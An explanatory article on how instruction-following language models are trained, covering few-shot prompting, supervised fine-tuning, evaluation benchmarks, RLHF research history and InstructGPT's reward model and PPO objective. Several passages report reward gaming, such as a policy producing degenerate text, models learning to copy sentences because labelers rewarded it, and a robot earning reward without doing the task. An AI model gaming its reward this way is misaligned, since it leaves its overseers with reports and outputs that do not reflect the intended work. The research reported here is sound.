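# How ChatGPT-style models are trained to follow instructions, and the attempts to replicate and explain it

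## What a base language model does with an instruction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a model of this kind, and so do its competitors. Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The result is a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further, first on example answers and then using feedback on its own answers, until it behaves as an assistant. A base model often does not answer the questions it is given, and post-training exists largely to change that.

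### Predicting the next token

Before text reaches the network, a program splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and progressively smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

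Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next receives more probability. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss that training pushes down is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Barolo glosses this as a measure of how "surprised" the model is by the text. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 8%, that position adds about 2.5 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.7, and at 100% nothing. No one has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position.

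To generate text, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and runs the network again on the result. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

### Why a request can lead to more requests

That loss is computed the same way for instructions as for any other text. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a sensible prediction about documents, because a page that contains one bare request may well be a list of them, whereas a page with an actual recipe would more likely start with a title and some ingredients. Even if the model has learned hundreds of tiramisu recipes, the prompt is weak evidence that one of them comes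 next.

In January 2022, OpenAI published an example in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a 6 year old. GPT-3 continued with more requests: to explain gravity to a 6 year old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT started its answer with "People went to the moon". Fortune (2022) reported GPT-3's behavior as a problem with what was then OpenAI's only commercial product. OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), attributed the behavior to the difference between predicting the next token of a web page and doing what a user asks, and argued that making a model bigger does not in itself remove that difference.

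Hewitt and colleagues compared two base models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on instructions. A judge model chose the base Llama-2-7B's answer 2.4% of the time and the base OLMo-7B's 4.7%, where 50% would mean equal quality. These figures are only a rough indication of how far base models fall short, because the models are small and date from 2023 and early 2024, and a lost comparison doesn't show whether the base model ignored the request or answered it badly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) still reports that base models do not reliably follow an instruction on its own, so its experiments put three worked examples before the question.

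### Few-shot prompting

Those worked examples are the standard workaround. Because a base model continues documents, the user can write a document whose most likely continuation is the desired answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this systematic in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. To get a translation, they gave the model several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence. They call this the few-shot setting, and typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. With one example the setting is called one-shot, and with only an instruction it is called zero-shot. The model's parameters stay fixed in all three settings, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

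Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, from 64.3% with none to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues also found that larger models often benefited more from examples. They left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or only recognizes one from pretraining.

Few-shot prompting only partly solves the tiramisu problem, though. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on GPT-3. Two of them each spent an hour looking for prompt prefixes that would make the model follow instructions, and the team kept the best one. Labelers, the people OpenAI paid to write and judge answers, preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and to GPT-3 with the best prefix in 71%. The prefix therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between 85% and an even 50% split. Base models prompted with examples also struggle with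 long outputs. *LIFEBench* (2025) prompted four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters this way and asked for texts of a stated length. At 8,192 words, all four did worse than their post-trained counterparts, and they sometimes stopped early or refused the task. The refusals are a little surprising, since one would expect them to come from post-training.

### Recognizing a request and meeting its constraints

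"Instruction following" covers two abilities, and much of the evidence on the subject mixes them. The first is recognizing a request as something to answer, which GPT-3 failed to do in the moon landing example. The second is meeting the constraints stated in the request, such as a word limit or a required format. A model that responds to "Give me a recipe for tiramisu in under 100 words" with a good 300-word recipe shows the first ability but not the second. If it responds with "Give me a recipe for cake", it has failed to recognize the request, even though its output is under 100 words.

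Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to mark separately, yes or no, whether an output "fails to follow the correct instruction / task" and whether it satisfied a constraint given in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures, but the two need not improve together. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of selecting a smaller, better subset of training examples. Selection raised scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full data did best on a test of explicit constraints.

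Skill at a task can also hide a failure to follow the instruction, because an ordinary benchmark rewards a model for doing the task as usual. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small models instructions that conflict with the usual way of doing three tasks: multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and mathematics problems. It scored the answers against the original answer key to show when a model had ignored the instruction and done the task as usual.

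### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

The direct remedy is to train the base model on requests paired with good answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and each example answer is a demonstration. For $k$ pairs of an instruction $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, Hewitt and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which is the average negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the instruction and on the answer so far. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens, as in pretraining. What differs is the text, which now consists of instructions with answers, and the fact that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. The model gets no credit for predicting the instruction.

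For this to work, the training text has to show where the instruction stops and the answer begins. Developers do this with a chat template, a fixed layout that they apply to every conversation. The one in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments consists of a start token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and the end-of-sequence token. When a person later types a message, the chat software places it in the same layout, adds the marker for the assistant's turn, and lets the model continue from there. In a sense the tuned model is still continuing a document. The document is now a transcript, and in all the transcripts from training an answer came after that marker. The names on the markers seem to matter little: when Hewitt and colleagues swapped the words "user" and "assistant" for the letters A and B, their conclusions held.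 (They also found that training on much less than instruction-answer pairs can produce the behavior.)

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains that it is hard to judge a base model's quality by talking to it, because it has not learned basic skills like answering questions. Tuned versions of Lucie-7B, an open French-English model, were therefore released mainly as an illustration.

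### Three ways to measure the result

In the oldest method, human preference, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. OpenAI's 85% figure for InstructGPT comes from such comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects them at scale. A visitor sends one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better response, and the site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The main weakness is that people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, whom OpenAI had screened and instructed, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They were also guessing at the intentions of customers they had never met. A vote also reflects the whole answer, so it can't separate recognizing a request from meeting its constraints, or either from a pleasant style.

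**Win rate with a model as judge.** Human votes are slow and expensive, so researchers often let a strong language model vote instead. The best-known version is AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe and repair. It has 805 fixed instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, gives a probability that the tested model's answer is the better of the two. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

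$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model and the baseline to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability. A model compared with itself scores 50%. A win rate means little unless the baseline is named. Hewitt and colleagues' 2.4% is against a tuned Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 Turbo would be a far harder baseline to beat.

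The judge is biased toward long answers. Dubois and colleagues found that the baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: which models are competing, how hard the instruction is, and the difference in length, transformed so that extra words count for less and less. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Length can still affect the corrected win rate, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey length instructions and moved its corrected win rate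 between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths. Differences of a few points between two models on this test therefore deserve suspicion unless their answers are about equally long.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test scored by a program instead of a judge. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as a word count, a forbidden word, JSON format or no commas. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with name, location and year, in less than 487 words. IFEval has a strict score and a loose score. If a prompt demands a certain closing line and the model puts that line in bold, the answer fails the strict score because the formatting asterisks prevent an exact match. The loose score also accepts answers that pass after the program removes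 such asterisks, the first line or the last line. This lets some bad answers pass too, since an essay over its word limit might meet the limit without its opening line. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts on the strict score, and PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, did so in 43.1%.

IFEval's results are easy to produce and repeat, but its program doesn't evaluate the content of an answer. An answer that names the wrong inventor of the ice rink can meet a word count as easily as a correct one. In principle, even a base model that continues the prompt with more requests could satisfy a ban on commas. IFEval therefore measures whether a response meets the constraints, largely without testing whether the model recognized the request.

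IFEval has also become easy for strong models, but a high score may not show how reliably a model follows instructions when a user words them differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt and counted a success only if a model passed the original and all nine. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three slightly alter the constraint or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450". GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models tested, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the sets of ten. The score of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

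Some of that drop is expected, since passing ten prompts in a row is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently at its original rate of about 4%, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that, so its failures cluster on certain prompts. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings 90.4% of the time, compared with 88.7% when the constraint or task changed and 86.5% when the prompt carried an extra requirement. Most of the other models also did better on rephrasings than on either of the other two changes. Rewording alone therefore caused some failures, but the best models of 2025 usually recognized a request however the user phrased it, and failed more often when the requirements changed slightly.

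## Learning from comparisons and from task collections, 2017 to 2021

The methods that turn a base model into an assistant come from two initially separate lines of research. From 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on people's choices between samples of the systems' behavior, first with simulated robots and video games, then with text. In 2021, groups at the Allen Institute for AI, Google and the BigScience collaboration fine-tuned language models on existing tasks rewritten as instructions, to test whether the models could then do tasks they had not been trained on.

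### Goals that are easier to judge than to write down

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This suits games with a score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula based on its sensor readings, and if the formula is only approximate, the robot may learn to earn a high reward without scrambling the egg. Imitation doesn't always work either, since people can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot whose body is very different from their own. But they can usually watch two attempts and tell which is better.

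A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward predictor, on a small number of human judgments and used its output as the reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better or chose "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers fitted the predictor to these choices, using the difference between two clips' total predicted rewards to calculate the probability that a person would prefer one of them, much as a difference in chess ratings predicts who will win. The policy trained on the predicted rewards, and contractors compared new clips of its behavior.

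With 700 comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The policies improved substantially in most of them, but the Qbert policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the same learning algorithm did better with human feedback than with the game's own score. Labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, whereas a policy that learns from the score has to pass cars by luck before it gets any reward. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

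All of those tasks already had a reward function. For a more direct test of the idea, the researchers chose the backflip, which is easy to describe in English but for which they had no formula. They taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

People had to keep comparing clips while the policy trained. When the reward predictor learned only from clips collected at the start, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A reward predictor is reliable only for behavior similar to what people have judged, and training keeps moving the policy away from that behavior.

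### Choosing between texts

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. Here the language model is the policy, and each token is an action. A reward model, the counterpart of the reward predictor, scores the finished text. GPT-2 received an excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. From four such continuations, labelers picked the most positive and happy one to train one model, and the most vividly descriptive one to train another.

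An earlier version of the project had asked labelers to rate text from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed, so the team asked them to choose between texts instead. After training on 5,000 choices for each style, labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices gave about the same quality.

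A reward for happy text alone would ruin the writing. Without any restraint, the model produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues prevented this with a KL penalty, a deduction for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for continuation $y$ of text $x$, $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely as before, the penalty is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Shifting toward happier text therefore increases the reward after the penalty only as long as the text remains fairly likely under the original GPT-2.

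One night a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The text stayed fluent, but training now favored whatever labelers would rate lowest. Because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the run finished.

Summaries were harder. Trained on 60,000 labeler choices for each of two sources, news articles and posts on the discussion site Reddit, the models became what the paper calls "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, though they skipped greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Copying did keep the summaries accurate: the researchers found no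 unsupported statements in 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 19 of 30 from a model fine-tuned on human-written ones. Still, the models had learned to copy because labelers rewarded it, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. When picking the best of four texts, two researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler only about 40%.

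### Better labels for Reddit summaries

The same OpenAI group responded mainly by improving the labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labelers to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post instead of four. They also trained every labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room, and collected choices in large batches, which left time to check quality. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

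The team started with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters that it had already fine-tuned on summaries written by the posts' authors. It then trained them further using a reward model and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm later used to train InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, versus 43% for a model ten times as large that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues attributed the difference to the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching human text token by token, so it doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it teaches the model to imitate poor summaries as well as good ones.

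Part of the gain came from length. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and this explained about a third of their advantage over supervised fine-tuning at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held equal, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time. The models also did well on news articles, which they had never trained on. On these the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, with texts about half as long. This suggests that it had learned something about good summaries in general. (Optimizing too hard against the reward model eventually made summaries worse, a problem that later replications studied more closely.)

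The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the comparisons and how much from careful human work. The supervised models imitated whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while the comparisons took trained labelers thousands of hours. A fairer baseline would have been a model fine-tuned on summaries written by the same labelers with similar effort, but the team couldn't afford to collect them.

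### Existing tasks rewritten as instructions

Research on task collections began with the observation that crowdworkers can do an unfamiliar task after reading a page of instructions. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model could do the same. They gathered the instructions that researchers had written for the crowdworkers behind nine existing datasets and divided them into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a paragraph. Each task in the collection, called Natural Instructions, has a definition, things to avoid, good and bad examples, and inputs with their correct outputs. The collection contains 193,000 of these input-output pairs.

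A model that does well on these tasks after training on them may have learned only those tasks. To test whether a model can follow instructions for new tasks, researchers train it on some tasks and test it on others, giving it the instructions for each test task. Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on another 12. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct output, BART scored 32 when it had instructions in both training and testing, and 13 when it had none. Separate models, each trained directly on one task, averaged 66.

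The score of 13 is a weak baseline, because without instructions the model had to guess what to do with each input. A more informative result is that adding training tasks improved performance on unseen tasks only for the models that received instructions. BART also beat a far larger GPT-3 model, which scored 24, but this result depended on the prompt. When the researchers removed the bad examples from the instructions, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's only to 35.

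### FLAN, T0 and the question of size

The 12 held-out tasks in Natural Instructions still resembled the training tasks, since both sets included tasks such as writing questions. At Google, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) set a stricter test in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed that whole cluster from training, along with the similar cluster on paraphrases. They therefore had to fine-tune a separate model for each cluster they tested. They called the procedure instruction tuning and the result FLAN.

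FLAN started from a base model with 137 billion parameters. Given only an instruction, it did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When Wei and colleagues replaced the instructions in the training data with bare inputs or with the name of the dataset, performance on unseen tasks fell substantially. However, instruction tuning did little for tasks that already look like next-token prediction, such as choosing the end of an unfinished sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

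FLAN's best-known finding is that the effect of instruction tuning depends on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the two largest models' performance on held-out tasks but worsened that of the three smaller ones. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has enough left over to learn how to follow instructions in general.

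A month later, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported the opposite of FLAN's result for small models. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, and a 3-billion-parameter version both improved on held-out tasks. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four types of task it had never trained on, including natural language inference. Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement with FLAN. T0's base model had first learned to fill in missing words, which they considered a more effective form of pretraining than only predicting the next token. Their prompts were also more varied, because they had encouraged the 36 contributors who wrote them to be creative. One prompt begins "I'm an administrator on the website Quora." Training on more prompts per dataset improved T0's typical score on most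 of the held-out datasets, while Wei and colleagues had found that adding templates made almost no difference.

Neither team tested these explanations separately. The capacity argument can't hold in general, since a 3-billion-parameter model benefited from a similar mixture of tasks. FLAN's threshold, somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters, is better read as specific to one family of models and one set of templates.

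For multiple-choice tasks, Sanh and colleagues computed the probability T0 gave each permitted answer and took the most probable one as its choice. A model can pass this test even if it would respond to the question with another question when left to write freely. The test therefore measures whether a model can use an instruction to pick the right answer, but not whether it would recognize a request and answer it, which GPT-3 failed to do when asked about the moon landing.

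### One task at a time, and tasks nobody asked for

By the end of 2021, research had shown that training on people's comparisons could improve a language model on a goal that no formula captured, but each model was trained for a single goal. Every input to the models in the summarization work was a text to summarize, so the models never had to follow an instruction or work out what the user wanted. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to extend to dialogue, translation and question answering, but had not tried it on a mixture of requests.

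FLAN and T0 covered many tasks, but both used existing datasets, and researchers tend to build datasets for tasks that are easy to score, like classification and short-answer questions. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues found that about 57% of the requests from OpenAI's customers called for open-ended writing. They also found that GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's or T0's data handled customers' requests no better than plain GPT-3 with a good prompt.

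## InstructGPT step by step, 2022

Ouyang and colleagues combined the two lines of research in InstructGPT by applying the procedure that had worked for summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers, trained a reward model on people's choices between answers, and then optimized the fine-tuned model against that reward model. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI separately trained the models that customers could use in January 2022, using the same human feedback but a "similar but slightly different" method.

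### Where the requests came from

The researchers needed instructions to train on, but GPT-3's customers rarely wrote any. They tended to write text for a base model to continue, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." So the researchers first asked labelers to make up requests. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access to GPT-3.

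OpenAI fine-tuned a first model on the labelers' answers to these requests. In January 2021 it made this model available in the Playground, a web page where customers try out models. The instructions customers sent it became the main source of prompts for the later stages. The researchers removed personal details from the training prompts and kept at most about 200 prompts per customer. They also split the data by customer, so the final test used requests from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

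| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The fine-tuning data was less varied than its size suggests. Labelers often wrote one instruction with many examples, and the researchers turned it into several training prompts by choosing different examples each time. The demonstration answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts written by labelers and 88 for prompts from customers.

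OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labeling through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It selected them with a test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized sensitive text and how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. A separate group of labelers who had not taken the test agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the selected group's 73%, so the consistency of the judgments does not seem to have come from the screening.

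While labelers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and avoiding harm. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first on most tasks. The models were therefore evaluated by a somewhat different standard from the one used to train them.

### Sixteen passes over the demonstrations

The first training step was supervised fine-tuning on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After one epoch, it was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, which is when developers would normally stop. But with more epochs the model's own answers kept improving, as judged by both labelers and the reward model, so the researchers used the reward model's score to decide which version to keep.

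These findings are compatible because the validation loss measures how much probability the model gives to one labeler's exact words, and a good answer can use quite different words. Stiennon and colleagues had described the same weakness of token-by-token imitation for summaries.

The model from this step served as the supervised baseline in the paper's comparisons. PPO started from a different model, which the researchers made by fine-tuning GPT-3 for only two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in, though they found that the exact choice made little difference to the final result.

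### Turning rankings into a score

For the reward model, labelers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 4 answers give 6 comparisons and 9 answers give 36. Ranking the answers together takes much less work than collecting each comparison separately.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter version could be unstable in training and would have cost much more to run. They trained it to minimize

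$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $r_\theta$ is the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer.

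Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.5 and another 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that a labeler will prefer the first answer. If the labeler does, the pair adds $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26, to the loss. If the labeler prefers the second answer, the pair adds about 1.46, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. Before the next step, the researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

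The loss is divided by $\binom{K}{2}$ because all the pairs from one ranking go into the same update. At first the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, so each answer turned up in as many as eight different updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Grouping the pairs by ranking solved this. It also saved computation, because the model had to process nine answers once each instead of 36 pairs.

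To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained the model on data from four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of labelers it had trained on 72.4% of the time and the choices of the new group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

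### PPO and the KL penalty

The last step doesn't use labelers. The model writes answers to customers' prompts, and the reward model scores them. Each answer gets only one score, even if it is hundreds of tokens long, and the score doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore uses another network, the value function, to predict the reward from the text written so far. A token has a positive advantage if the outcome after it is better than the value function predicted, and a negative advantage if it is worse. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage. InstructGPT's value function also had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model.

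A large update based on a limited sample of answers can ruin a policy. PPO discourages this by limiting how much it rewards any change in a token's probability. In the notation of *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), it maximizes

$$J_{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}\big(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

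Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$, and $r_t(\theta)$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. This ratio is unrelated to the reward model's score $r_\theta$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint.

For InstructGPT, $\epsilon$ was 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it, the objective stops increasing once the probability reaches 12%. If an update accidentally lowers the probability to 5% instead, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training still pushes the probability back up. Schulman and colleagues, who introduced the algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), call the result a pessimistic bound because clipping can lower the estimated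 value of a change but never raise it.

In each iteration, InstructGPT generated 512 answers. The researchers split them into eight batches of 64, updated the model once on each batch, and then used the updated model to generate another 512. They stopped after 256,000 answers, which is about 500 iterations and roughly eight answers for each of the 31,000 prompts.

Clipping limits changes only within an iteration, so the model could still drift a long way across 500 iterations. The KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had used on GPT-2 limits this overall drift. InstructGPT's training applies the penalty at each token, measuring drift from the supervised model that PPO started from. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the model from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

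Ouyang and colleagues added one more term, which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. The full objective is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[R(x, y)\big] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy in training and $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \big(\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

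Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model. The first expectation is over customers' prompts $x$ and the policy's answers $y$, and the second is over text $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. They call models trained without the pretraining term "PPO" and models trained with it "PPO-ptx". "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

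With $\beta$ at 0.02, the KL penalty leaves room for large changes to individual answers as long as the reward model scores them clearly higher. Suppose the answer that scored 1.5 is 50 tokens long and PPO has made each token 22% more likely than it was under the supervised model. The whole answer is then about 20,000 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is about 10, so the penalty is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$, and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.3. PPO would have to make each token about 3.3 times as likely for the penalty to erase the answer's lead over the one that scored 0.3, assuming that one has no penalty. The penalty still affected quality. Labelers rated the results best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 or 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

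### The alignment tax

The researchers added the pretraining term because the first PPO models had become worse at things GPT-3 could already do. They call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as people want. They worried that developers would avoid a method with a high tax and use less well-behaved models instead.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests, all run with worked examples in the prompt. In SQuAD v2 and DROP, a model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

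| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Under these conditions the pretraining term recovered most of what PPO had lost, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

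Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler fix, didn't work. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its normal value did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. A likely reason the scores didn't recover is that the penalty is computed only on answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly affect how the model handles other kinds of text, whereas the pretraining term trains the model on such text.

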